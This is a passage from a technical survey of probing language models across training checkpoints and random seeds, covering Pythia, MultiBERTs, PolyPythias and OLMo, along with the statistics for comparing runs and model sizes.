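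At any one checkpoint, the counts differ between numbers only because the numbers appear at different rates, and a number's rate may correlate with how easy it is. Across checkpoints, every count grows in proportion to training time. The counts therefore add almost no information beyond each number's overall frequency and the training step.

Between steps 91,000 and 117,000, the gap rose by 14.4 points in 12B and by 20.2 points in 2.8B. Repetition may have contributed, because Biderman and colleagues used the deduplicated models, which begin repeating their training text near step 98,700. However, EleutherAI apparently trained the current pythia-2.8b-deduped on the standard Pile and stopped before completing one pass through it. If Biderman and colleagues tested that model, the gap can widen without any repetition, and the counts for 2.8B came from the wrong data, although the error is probably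 small for common numbers.

The exact order is more useful for rare information. Suppose a person's name occurs 16 times in the training data, at random points. By halfway through the run, the model will have seen it eight times on average, with a standard deviation of two. About 4% of such names will have appeared at least 12 times by then, and another 4% no more than four times. For a number that occurs a million times, the standard deviation at halfway is only 0.1% of the expected count.

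A researcher could do the same kind of study with a probe. Gurnee and colleagues already have labels for people's occupations, so the researcher could train an occupation probe on the halfway checkpoint using one set of people, then test it on others who each have 16 mentions in total, comparing those with many early mentions against those with few. The two groups differ only because of the random shuffle, so a higher score for the first group would be good evidence that the mentions themselves produced the representation. The same groups would work for every model in the standard suite, so comparing sizes would show whether larger models need fewer mentions. He and colleagues did part of this with their WordNet probes by controlling for how common each token is, but they took their counts from separate text and not from the data Pythia had been trained on by each checkpoint.

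### A difference between sizes or between runs

The extra 14M runs show that a single run can be misleading about some questions. In about half of them, the head that attended most to the disambiguating word was in layer 3, and in the rest it was in layer 4. Two runs of the same model would therefore have this head in different layers about half the time. If a researcher found it in layer 3 of 14M and layer 4 of 31M, the difference would not be evidence of an effect of size, although the timing of the head's appearance could still be reliable.

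A steady trend across many sizes is less likely to arise by chance than a difference between two. If size had no effect, the larger of two models would still score higher half the time, but five models would rank in order of size only 1 time in 120. The word-sense scores rise by about 0.16 for every tenfold increase in parameters, with a standard error of 0.02 across nine sizes. Luck is not a reasonable explanation for that trend, though learning rate and the other settings that vary with size may contribute to it. The 6.9B model scored slightly higher than the 12B model, but that could easily be luck.

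Several of the more interesting claims about size are based on one or two models. These include the claims that 410M has more general attention heads, that 6.9B and 12B start slowly on the task with John and Mary, and that the 160M circuit for that task lacks a type of head that detects repeated names and that Tigges and colleagues found in the larger models. Van der Wal and colleagues have released nine more runs each of 160M and 410M, so anyone can check the claims about those two sizes without training a model. Checking the slow start would require new training runs, but only their early part. At the speeds that Biderman and colleagues report, the first 10,000 steps would take about 2,300 GPU-hours for 6.9B and 5,100 for 12B.

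## Evidence from repeated training runs: MultiBERTs and PolyPythias

Unlike Pythia, which varies model size, suites of repeated runs keep the size and recipe fixed and train the model several times with new seeds, so differences between the runs come from chance. The main suites of this kind are MultiBERTs and PolyPythias. In both, the broad timing of linguistic development changes little from one seed to the next, but the directions that encode linguistic information in the models' representations change a great deal. The PolyPythias models' answers to individual questions also change a great deal between seeds.

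In the earlier notation, a probe's score on one run is μ + *d* + *e*, where μ is the average over all possible runs, *d* is the chance effect of the batches, and *e* is everything else. The average of *R* independent runs has a variance of (σ<sub>d</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>e</sub><sup>2</sup>)/*R* around μ. The spread between runs can also be used to estimate σ<sub>d</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>e</sub><sup>2</sup>, which is impossible with a single run per size. Estimating the two variances separately requires runs that change only the initial weights or only the data.

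### MultiBERTs

BERT is a 2018 Google model that learns mainly by filling in masked words. For *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained its base version, with 12 layers and a width of 768, 25 times on Wikipedia and books. Each run took two million steps and about 4.5 days on 16 TPU chips. Each run had its own initial weights and its own shuffle of the data, so a difference between two models at the same step could come from either the initial weights or the data order.

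Five of the runs also have 28 intermediate checkpoints each, saved every 20,000 steps up to step 200,000 and every 100,000 steps after that.

The runs give similar results on ordinary tests but differ more on hard ones. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned the models (trained them further) to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Two models from different pretraining runs gave the same answer on 90.1% of ordinary examples, compared with 93.6% for two fine-tuned from the same run. On examples built to defeat a common shortcut, the figures were 81.9% and 88.3%, and accuracy varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining run.

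### The Multi-Bootstrap

A result from several runs depends on which runs someone happened to train and on which test examples someone happened to label. The usual error bar covers only the examples. Sellam and colleagues proposed a procedure, the Multi-Bootstrap, that covers both:

1. Put the results in a table with one row per run and one column per test example.
2. Draw as many runs as the table has, at random and with replacement, so some appear twice and others not at all.
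3. Draw the same number of test examples as the table has, also with replacement, and use these examples for every drawn run.
4. Average the score over the drawn runs and examples.
5. Repeat many times (they used 1,000) and use the spread of the averages as the uncertainty.

To compare two conditions, a researcher must first decide whether the runs are paired. Two checkpoints of the same run are paired, so each draw uses the same runs and examples for both. Models trained separately, such as two different sizes, are normally unpaired, so the researcher draws runs independently for each but uses the same examples for both. The p-value for an improvement is the fraction of draws in which the difference is negative.

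In this invented paired example, three runs each have an early and a late checkpoint, and a probe labels four test words at both. An entry is +1 if the late probe corrects an early mistake, −1 if it makes a new one, and 0 if nothing changes.

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run B | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run C | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The average gain is 2/12, or 17 percentage points. One draw might pick runs A, A and C and words 1, 1, 2 and 3. Run A then averages 0.75 and run C averages −0.25, so the draw's average gain is (0.75 + 0.75 − 0.25)/3 ≈ 0.42. This table is small enough to compute all 6,912 equally likely draws. The gain is negative in 20% of them and zero in another 13%, so the improvement is far from established. Resampling only the words would give a p-value of 0.14, and resampling only the runs would give 0.15, both too low.

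With many runs and examples, the proof behind the method implies that the variance of the average score is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n_{\text{run}}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{ex}}^2}{n_{\text{ex}}}$$

where σ<sub>run</sub> is the standard deviation between runs and σ<sub>ex</sub> the standard deviation between examples, each after averaging over the other. Labelling more words shrinks only the second term. If runs differ by 1 point and there are five of them, the standard error can't fall below 0.45 points however large the test set is.

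Resampling five runs understates the variance between them by a fifth on average, and resampling three understates it by a third, so borderline p-values from probing the five MultiBERTs with checkpoints are suspect. The proof also covers only scores that are averages over examples, such as accuracy. Sellam and colleagues expect the method to work for many other metrics, but codelength includes the length of the probe's description, which doesn't belong to any one example. For codelength, it is simpler to resample only the runs, as long as researchers report that they did so.

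### A worked case: gender bias

Sellam and colleagues applied the method to a classifier that takes BERT's frozen activations as input and predicts whether a pronoun refers to a person named by occupation, such as "the nurse". The classifier is in effect a probe with a hidden layer. They measured bias as the correlation between how strongly its predictions favored one gender for each of 60 occupations and official US figures on the gender makeup of those occupations.

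They then trained each of the 25 models for 50,000 more steps on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. The average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261, with a paired p-value of 0.001. Correlations ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 in the original models and from 0.0 to 0.4 in the treated ones. Someone who compared one treated model with a different untreated one could easily have concluded that the treatment increased bias.

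The MultiBERTs paper also reports results for 25 new models trained from scratch on the swapped text. These averaged 0.192, against 0.256 for the models with extra training, with an unpaired p-value of 0.132. Resampling only the runs gave a p-value of 0.005, which would have looked like a clear success, while resampling only the occupations gave 0.053. With just 60 occupations, the choice of test items added too much uncertainty to ignore.

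Training the classifier repeatedly on one model doesn't replace repeated pretraining. With 25 classifiers trained on each model, measured bias averaged 0.368 for one pretraining run and 0.571 for another (p = 0.009). A study that used only the first model would estimate that model's bias precisely but would give a poor estimate of the bias BERT's training recipe usually produces.

The paired form suits developmental probing especially well. For the five runs with checkpoints, Sellam and colleagues compared models fine-tuned after one million and two million steps of pretraining. On the sentence-inference task above, accuracy rose from 83.7% to 84.4% (p < 0.001). On a similar task with a much smaller test set, it rose more, from 64.4% to 65.5%, but the p-value was 0.141.

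### Probing the MultiBERTs over time

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues trained probes on checkpoints from those five runs. Many tasks were already close to their final scores at step 20,000, the earliest released checkpoint after the start, so the researchers trained new models from the five original sets of initial weights and saved 29 checkpoints up to that step. The original corpus wasn't public, so they trained these models on similar but not identical text. Including the official checkpoints, they had 290 in total, on which they trained 2,610 probes for nine tasks.

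They recorded each probe's F1 score and its codelength relative to step 0. They also measured how far the probe's directions moved. If *Q*<sub>A</sub> and *Q*<sub>B</sub> are matrices whose perpendicular unit columns span the directions of two probes, the subspace angles are

$$\varphi_i = \arccos\left(\sigma_i(Q_A^\top Q_B)\right)$$

where σ<sub>i</sub> is the *i*-th singular value. An angle of 0° means a shared direction and 90° means perpendicular ones. Each probe also learned how much weight to give each layer, and the weighted average of the layer numbers shows how deep in the network it found the information.

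F1 rose most steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, but the tasks levelled off at different times:

| Task | F1 during training |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech, topic | Above 90% of the final score by about step 10,000 |
| Semantic tags | Similar, with more variation |
| Syntactic dependencies, coreference | Most of the gain by step 10,000, then a slow rise until about 100,000 |
| Named entities | Slow gains that continue past 100,000 |
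| Sentiment, inference between sentences | Early growth and another small rise after 100,000 |
| Question answering | Mostly near the 50% chance level, with some gain after 100,000 |

F1 alone is an incomplete measure of what models learn, both early and late in training. At step 0, the probes for parts of speech and coreference already scored above 60%, probably by memorizing words. Later, codelength for parts of speech kept falling after F1 had levelled off. F1 for closed classes such as determiners and pronouns settled by about step 10,000, while F1 for nouns, people and organizations kept improving. Models probably need much more text to learn names, which are an open-ended set.

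Scores and the depth at which the probes found the information varied little between the five seeds. But at the same step, the directions of probes on different runs were always more than 80° apart, close to what unrelated directions would give. The angle was only about 60° between probes on an original model and on the one retrained from the same initial weights with slightly different text.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that initial weights affect these subspaces more than small differences in the data do. This is true of the raw directions, but the runs may still organize information in the same way. Two networks could have the same arrangement of words, with one rotated relative to the other, and still have subspaces nearly 90° apart. Testing for such a rotation requires aligning the two sets of activations before comparing the probes.

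### PolyPythias

PolyPythias extends repeated runs to five sizes of Pythia (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M). Van der Wal and colleagues trained each size nine more times on the standard Pile, for a total of 50 runs including the originals. Each run has Pythia's usual 154 checkpoints. They call the original run of each size seed 0, although its actual seed is 1234. They probed for seven of the nine tasks above, leaving out question answering and inference between sentences.

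At every size, F1 began to improve around step 1,000, rose quickly until about step 10,000, and then stayed level for most tasks, apart from the late decline in small models. The codelength ratio followed the same course. The earlier finding that models above 100M parameters encode semantic information more efficiently than those below, by 5 to 10 points of codelength ratio, is based on averages over ten runs per size. A single lucky run therefore can't plausibly explain the gap, but other differences between the sizes still could.

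The angle between a probe and its counterpart at the next checkpoint rose until about step 1,000, stayed high until step 10,000 and then fell to around 20°. This angle measures how fast probes change within one run, so it does not show whether two runs end up with the same directions.

The very high correlations between model sizes reported earlier, such as 0.99 for F1, are weaker evidence about timing than they seem. Van der Wal and colleagues joined the curves for all seven tasks end to end before correlating them. Two sizes will therefore correlate highly if both start with low scores, finish with high ones and do worse on the same tasks, even if one learns syntax somewhat later.

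They also point out that MultiBERTs and PolyPythias models learn at about the same time, which is true when measured in steps but not in tokens. A MultiBERTs batch has at most 131,072 tokens, a sixteenth of Pythia's, so by step 10,000 a MultiBERTs model has trained on about 1.3 billion tokens and a Pythia model on 21 billion. MultiBERTs also warm up the learning rate for 10,000 steps, so their steep rise starts at 10% of the peak rate, compared with about 70% in Pythia. This is weak evidence that reaching the peak rate doesn't trigger the rise, but the two families differ in too many other ways to be sure.

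The phase names can also be confusing. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues call steps 1,000 to 10,000 the "critical learning phase", but van der Wal and colleagues call those steps the initial phase and use "critical" for steps 10,000 to 100,000.

### Similar scores, different answers

Two runs can have the same accuracy and get different questions right. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

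$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. PolyPythias compares each new run with the original run of the same size. On two sets of science questions, kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. With four options and chance agreement of 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means two finished models give the same answer to about 62% of the questions.

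Agreement between runs was highest early in training, when the models had learned least. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all runs start with the same wrong default answers and then diverge as they learn. High agreement between early checkpoints is therefore not evidence that the runs have learned the same thing.

These kappas come from benchmark answers, not probes. Computing the same statistic on the labels that probes assign to individual words would show whether probes with equal F1 on two runs also mislabel the same words.

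### The two unstable 410M runs

The two 410M runs with loss spikes are seeds 3 and 4. Van der Wal and colleagues flagged a run if its final accuracy on some task was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. Only these two of the 50 runs met this criterion. The rule is fairly blunt for a group of ten runs, because bad runs inflate the standard deviation used to judge them. If two of the ten were equally bad and the other eight identical, both bad runs would sit at exactly two standard deviations, and the rule would flag neither. Comparing each run with the median would avoid this.

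Van der Wal and colleagues identified the same two runs with a second method that used only the weights. They summarized each checkpoint with 14 statistics, such as the size and variance of the weights, and fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of five states. Normal runs moved through the states in order. Seeds 3 and 4 deviated from the usual sequence well before their scores dropped, and later returned to earlier states. The method doesn't yet work as an early warning, because predicting final performance required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

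Timing also appears less regular at 410M under this method. In the 160M runs, the first change of state always came at step 2,000. In the 410M runs, even excluding the two unstable outliers, it came at step 18,000 on average, plus or minus 22,600. Part of that spread may be an artefact, because the statistics were standardized across all ten runs and the outliers would have distorted the scale.

Any study of the 410M runs should report results with and without seeds 3 and 4, because those two runs are unstable. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) uses seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so one of its five 410M models is unstable. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) uses all ten seeds, including both unstable ones, across 40 checkpoints. The probing curves in the PolyPythias paper are averages over seeds, which the two unstable runs can pull down.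 Its benchmark plots use medians, which are less sensitive to outliers.

### A new data seed changes the sequences themselves

A new data seed does more than put the same sequences in a different order. EleutherAI's software shuffles whole documents before joining and cutting them, so a new shuffle moves the cuts. Take documents A, B and C with 5, 3 and 4 tokens, and sequences of 6 tokens:

| Document order | First sequence | Second sequence |
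|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | All of A, first token of B | Rest of B, all of C |
| C, A, B | All of C, first two tokens of A | Rest of A, all of B |

With the first order, the model can use the beginning of A to predict its end, but with the second, the end of A starts a new sequence and must be predicted without access to the beginning. Van der Wal and colleagues therefore prefer the term "batch composition" to "data order". Because a run covers only about 90% of the Pile, different seeds should also leave out different text.

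Researchers who relate a probe's score to the text a model has already seen must repeat their counts of that text for each seed. EleutherAI released the indices needed to reconstruct the data, but Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues found that the indices for seed 2 were missing (*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, 2026).

EleutherAI published the shuffled data by seed number, which suggests that all five sizes used the same batches for a given seed. If so, PolyPythias is effectively ten small suites, each with a shared data order, and can be used to estimate ρ, the correlation between sizes in how batch order affects scores. Researchers could check whether seeds that score above average at 70M also do so at 160M. Ten seeds give a rough answer at best, because a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to differ from zero at the usual 5% level, and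 variation from the initial weights will weaken the measured correlation.

### Separating initial weights from data

PolyPythias also includes six 160M runs meant to separate the two sources of randomness, three with only a new data seed and three with only a new weight seed. Nishida and colleagues used both sets to score each training example by how far its update moved the model's weights towards their final values, and tracked which kinds of text scored highest and lowest at each stage of training. The patterns were nearly identical across the weight-only runs and varied slightly more across the data-only runs. They suggested that the data might matter more than the initial weights.

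That comparison is not valid, because Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) discovered in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the released weight-only models were not trained with different weight seeds. If those runs also share their data, as intended, they are nearly repeats of a single run and would look alike however much initial weights matter. The data-only result is still evidence that a new data seed does not change the broad pattern.

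Tang and colleagues trained two new 160M models with the original data order but different initial weights, plus a copy of the original for comparison. They used these models to study subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's preference from seemingly unrelated data. They fine-tuned a teacher model to favour an animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, trained a student model on those numbers, and measured how much this raised the student's probability of naming the animal. Across many training settings, they counted the students that named it with higher probability than any control student did.

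| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among them, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Sharing initial weights helped much more than sharing the data order, which fits the smaller angles between MultiBERTs models with the same initial weights. Both results concern how compatible two models are internally, so they don't show which seed causes more variation in a probe's score.

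Measuring that would require probing more than three genuine weight-only runs and more than three data-only runs. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to about six times the estimate. With ten, it extends from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. Before using any weight-only run, a researcher should compare its step-0 checkpoint with the original's, since identical weights would reveal the fault. A data-only run and a full run with the same seed number also may not share a data order.

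### Claims about timing and size

The best-supported claim about timing is that linguistic learning starts near step 1,000. It holds for averages over ten seeds at each of five sizes, and Rivière and Trott found the same for word senses in every 14M run. Ten runs are too few to rule out exceptions, since a pattern that occurs in only three quarters of possible runs would still appear in all ten about 6% of the time.

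Other changes are less regular. When Tang and colleagues used checkpoints of the same 160M run as teacher and student, the preference passed from teacher to student weakly at first and then much more strongly, but the step at which transfer strengthened varied between runs. When students instead learned from the teacher's full probabilities, transfer was present by step 4,000 whether or not the models shared weights or data. Researchers therefore can't assume that a new property will appear as predictably as syntax does.

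Some differences between model sizes also persist across random seeds. Nishida and colleagues found that scientific and technical text made up a growing share of the least useful examples as the 160M models trained, but a shrinking share as the 410M models trained. This pattern held in all three of their 160M runs and both stable 410M runs.

PolyPythias can't test claims about models above 410M parameters, where instability is a particular concern. Two unstable runs out of ten (seeds 3 and 4) are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%, and nobody knows how the rate changes with model size. If a larger model was trained only once, a milder form of the same instability could be mistaken for an effect of size.

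Other model families offer limited help. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* uses GPT-2 models with five seeds at each of two sizes, but the larger has only 345M parameters, and the study dropped one seed at both sizes because of a known fault in one of the larger model's runs. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with 21 checkpoints each, but these were never made public. DataDecide, a 2025 suite built to compare training corpora, may be the most useful set of larger models. Tang and colleagues used 1B models from it that share a corpus but start from different weights, so researchers can at least measure how much chance matters at that size under another training recipe.

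## Evidence from OLMo and from comparisons across model families

PolyPythias stops at 410 million parameters, and even the largest Pythia model trained on only 300 billion tokens. OLMo, a series of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, goes up to 32 billion parameters and about 6 trillion tokens. Its developers publish the training text and many checkpoints, but most OLMo sizes can't have trained on the same batches at the same steps. OLMo is therefore better for checking whether a Pythia finding holds under a different training recipe than for measuring the effect of size. Findings about the order in which abilities appear carry over fairly well, and much better than findings about their exact timing.

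### What each generation holds fixed

The first release, *OLMo* (2024), included a 1B model and two 7B models, with more than 500 checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps. It also came with tools for reconstructing the training order and looking up the text a model was trained on at any step. Its tokenizer was Pythia's with a few extra tokens for masked personal data, so the two suites tokenize text almost identically.

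OLMo 2 uses a larger vocabulary, taken from the tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) gives the settings for three model sizes, which determine the tokens per step, the final learning rates and the tokens per parameter.

| Setting | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 40 | 64 |
| Width | 4,096 | 5,120 | 5,120 |
| Sequences per batch | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
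| Tokens per step | 4.2 million | 8.4 million | 8.4 million |
| Peak learning rate | 3.0 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 9.0 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 6.0 × 10<sup>−4</sup> |
| End of warm-up (step 2,000) | 8.4 billion tokens | 16.8 billion tokens | 16.8 billion tokens |
| Pretraining tokens | 3.90 trillion | 5.00 trillion | 6.06 trillion |
| Final pretraining learning rate, share of peak | 20% | 10% | 11% |
| Tokens per parameter | 557 | 385 | 189 |

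The 7B, 13B and 32B models share a corpus, a tokenizer and a sequence length of 4,096 tokens. Their starting weights also come from the same distribution, whereas Pythia's published rules scale the starting weights with model size. The corpus has 3.9 trillion tokens. The 7B model trained on it for one pass, the 13B for about 1.3 passes and the 32B for about 1.6.

The 13B and 32B models have the same width, so a linear probe has the same number of inputs on both. They still differ in depth, learning rate and whether attention heads share keys and values. The 32B model's 40 heads share eight sets, while each of the 13B model's heads has its own.

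Comparing Pythia with OLMo 2 helps test whether learning rate explains differences between model sizes. Pythia's 6.9B and 12B models have the same peak learning rate, but OLMo 2's 13B model has three times the peak rate of its 7B model. If a probe result changes in the same way from the smaller to the larger model in both families, the learning rate is an unlikely explanation.

The OLMo 2 1B model has an extra set of 37 early checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000. Reblitz-Richardson puts the last at about 76 billion tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens per step, which is half the 7B model's batch size.

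In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B and a 32B model on a new mix of about 6 trillion tokens. They released every intermediate checkpoint they had saved, along with the actual training tokens. Pretraining used 5.9 trillion tokens for the 7B model and 5.5 trillion for the 32B. Both models then went through mid-training, a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens of selected data, and a final stage on long documents, which used 50 billion tokens for the 7B and 100 billion for the 32B.

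The last 7B pretraining checkpoint is step 1,413,814, which implies about 4.2 million tokens per step. Reblitz-Richardson gives about 10 trillion tokens for this checkpoint, which is more than the whole pretraining run. The 32B model apparently has batches twice as large. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) uses an early 32B checkpoint at 8.4 billion tokens, which would be step 1,000 at 8.4 million tokens per step.

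### Most sizes cannot share a data order

Most OLMo models can't share a data order in Pythia's strict sense because their batch sizes differ. By step 1,000, the OLMo 2 1B model had been trained on about 2.1 billion tokens, the 7B on 4.2 billion, and the 13B and 32B on 8.4 billion. Olmo 3's two sizes have the same problem.

OLMo 2's 13B and 32B models might be the exception, since their corpus, sequence length and batch size all match. But the recipe that Walsh and colleagues describe doesn't mention a common order, so it isn't safe to assume one. Running the rank test on the 32B model against the 13B model's training order could show whether they share it. Kuditipudi and colleagues have detected OLMo training orders in 12 models fine-tuned from OLMo, using about 5 million tokens of text per test. They thank two OLMo developers for help in reconstructing the data, so recovering an order may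 take some work.

Without a shared order, researchers can still compare sizes after the same number of tokens, but the models will have seen individual words different numbers of times. If a word should have occurred *n* times by then in each of two independently shuffled runs, the two counts will typically differ by about

$$\sqrt{2n}, \qquad \text{or a fraction } \sqrt{2/n} \text{ of the expected count}$$

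If a word is expected to appear 10,000 times in training, the counts for two models differ by about 1.4%, which hardly matters. For a name expected to appear 10 times, they differ by about 45%, so studies of rare words need a separate count for each model. Subtracting one model size's score from another's also no longer cancels any of the noise from the batches.

### Repeated runs at the end of training

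OLMo 2 provides repeated runs at sizes far above 410M, but only for the end of training. In this stage, called mid-training, the learning rate falls to zero while the model trains on higher-quality web pages, academic text and mathematics. Walsh and colleagues ran this stage three times for the 7B model, each time on 50 billion tokens in a different random order, and averaged the resulting weights. For the 13B and 32B models, they did three runs of 100 billion tokens and one of 300 billion, then averaged the weights from all four.

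Each set of three equal-length runs starts from the same pretrained model, so probing the runs separately would show how much a score depends on data order during the last 1% to 2% of training. The effect of data order over a full run is probably larger, because updates are small that late in training. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of how much scores vary.

Data order measurably affects the models' predictions. Kuditipudi and colleagues generated text from one of the three runs and compared its probability under that run with its probability under the other two. With 640 tokens of text, the median p-value was 0.006 for the 1B models and 0.0014 for the 7B models, although individual results varied widely.

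The averaging also complicates developmental probing. The released 7B, 13B and 32B base models are averages, so they aren't points on any single training path. If a researcher adds one to the end of a pretraining curve, a jump in the probe's score could come from the new data, the falling learning rate or the averaging. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* reports that the released 1B model comes from a single mid-training run, so a plot of the released models by size would compare one unaveraged model with three averages. That study avoids the problem by following one mid-training run for each size.

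### Four probes on the early 1B checkpoints

Reblitz-Richardson trained four probes on each of the 37 early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B. Each probe sorts pairs of similar sentences into two classes, using activations averaged over the sentence. The table gives the first step at which each probe's accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reached 70%. For comparison, it includes the accuracy of a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a sentence but ignores their order.

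| Distinction | Example | Bag of words | First step at 70% | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded or neutral word | "betrayed" or "greeted" | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Positive or negative adjective | "excellent" or "terrible" | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral or immoral act with the same verb | lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Grammatical or ungrammatical | "the finished report" or "finished the report" | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

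The probes succeed in exactly the order of their bag-of-words scores, starting with the task that is easiest to solve from the words alone, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges. Their order is therefore weak evidence that the model learns moral vocabulary before grammar. Averaging the activations over a sentence also discards much of the information about word order, which puts the grammar probe at a particular disadvantage. The order of the last two probes is itself uncertain, because the third reached 70% anywhere from step 4,000 to step 7,000 depending on how the sentences were split into training and test sets.

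A stricter test gives better evidence that the model learned more than individual words. The sentences about moral and immoral acts come in four types, which share almost none of the words that distinguish moral from immoral. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three types and tested it on the fourth. On the finished model, the probe scored 85% and the bag-of-words classifier scored 60%. As the model trained, the probe's accuracy on this test rose from 55% at step 0 to 67% at step 2,000, passed 70% by step 3,000 and levelled off near 82% around step 9,000. The distinction appeared about 2,000 steps earlier on this test than in the table.

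The study's main proposal is to keep measuring after accuracy levels off by adding noise to the activations. For the probe *f*<sub>ℓ</sub> at layer ℓ, the critical noise is

$$\sigma_\ell^* = \min\{\sigma : A(f_\ell, h_\ell + \varepsilon) < 0.6\}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

where *A* is accuracy on test sentences, *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> their activations and σ one of seven noise levels from 0.1 to 100. For the probe on morally loaded words, the average critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, while accuracy barely moved. That seems to show the representation becoming more fragile. But after Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the activations to the same typical size at every layer and checkpoint, critical noise stayed roughly flat, going from 13.8 to 15.0. Most of the decline therefore reflects a change in the size of the activations.

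It's safer to rescale the noise at every checkpoint, even when following one layer over time. Reblitz-Richardson recommends unscaled noise for that case and treats activation size as a problem only when comparing layers. But in the study, between steps 4,000 and 36,000, unscaled critical noise fell from 8.6 to 1.4 in the early layers, from 16.7 to 3.0 in the middle layers and from 30 to 10 in the late layers. Rescaling removed the decline in the average, so the activations must have changed size over time within layers too.

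The noise test may still be useful for comparing models with the same accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned three copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint, one on fairy tales, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on Darwin. The probe scored 74% or 75% on all three. After rescaling, critical noise was 1.75 for fairy tales, 1.37 for the repeated statements and 1.87 for Darwin. This result is promising but needs repeating, because the 95% confidence interval for the gap between fairy tales and repeated statements runs from 0.01 to 0.91 and each text had only one fine-tuning run.

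### A probe compared with the model's own answers

Rubin and colleagues tested whether Olmo 3 32B could report a disturbance in its own activations. They gave the model nine short numbered sentences and added a vector to the activations of every word in one of them. The added vector was four times as long as a typical activation. They asked the model which sentence they had altered, and also tested whether a linear probe could identify it from the model's activations at the position where it would answer. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

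| Checkpoint | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 37.2% | Not given |
| 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

This resembles the gap in Pythia-6.9B, where a probe could tell singular from plural subjects before the model chose the right verb. A similar gap in a much larger model with a different recipe makes it less likely that the Pythia result was a quirk. Still, the tasks are very different, since one involves grammar and the other an artificial disturbance.

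The probe already scored 37% at step 0, well above chance, because attention carries traces of a large disturbance to later positions even in an untrained network. Pretraining made the location much easier to read from this existing signal. The score reached 98% by step 1,000, but with no checkpoint in between, it's impossible to tell whether the rise took most of that interval or only a small part.

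The model's improvement may not come from ordinary pretraining alone. The released base model, which scored 89.6%, has also been through mid-training, in which Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning that could have taught it how to answer such a question. The probe also learned from 288 labelled trials at a time, while the model got no examples.

Adding the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0 lowered the base model's own accuracy from 89.6% to 37.7%. Rubin and colleagues chose the layer-0 setting after trying many others, partly because the finished model answered best there, so the size of the gap applies only to that setting.

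### Why agreement is informative and disagreement is not

Suppose a study of Pythia finds that one property appears before another. This order may hold for language models generally, or it may depend on something particular to Pythia's recipe. For illustration, assume that a study of a second model family would find the same order 90% of the time if the pattern is general, and 30% of the time if it depends on the recipe. Finding the same order in the second family would then triple the odds that the pattern is general (0.9/0.3 = 3). Finding it in a third family with an independent recipe would triple them again.

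Comparisons across model families work best when the families differ as much as possible. If two models differ in corpus, tokenizer, batch size and learning rate but show the same pattern, the pattern doesn't require either model's particular choice of these. Pythia-6.9B and OLMo 2 7B are a convenient pair because both have 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and a width of 4,096, but almost everything about their training differs.

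If the second family doesn't show the pattern, the odds that it is general fall by a factor of seven (0.7/0.1 = 7). But unrelated models differ in many ways, and only matched runs can narrow down which difference is responsible.

Agreement between model families can mislead in two ways. First, the families may have more in common than they seem to. Pythia and OLMo are both transformers trained mostly on English text, with a learning rate that warms up and then decays slowly, so their agreement can't show that a pattern would survive without those features. Second, the test itself may produce the pattern. The four probes on OLMo 2 1B would probably succeed in the same order on any language model, because the words alone predict the labels better in some datasets than in others. Running the same test on untrained models and on the words alone helps detect this.

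It is also safer to compare patterns within each family, such as the order in which ten properties appear, than to compare raw scores, which depend on the tokenizer and model width as well.

### The order in which models learn skills

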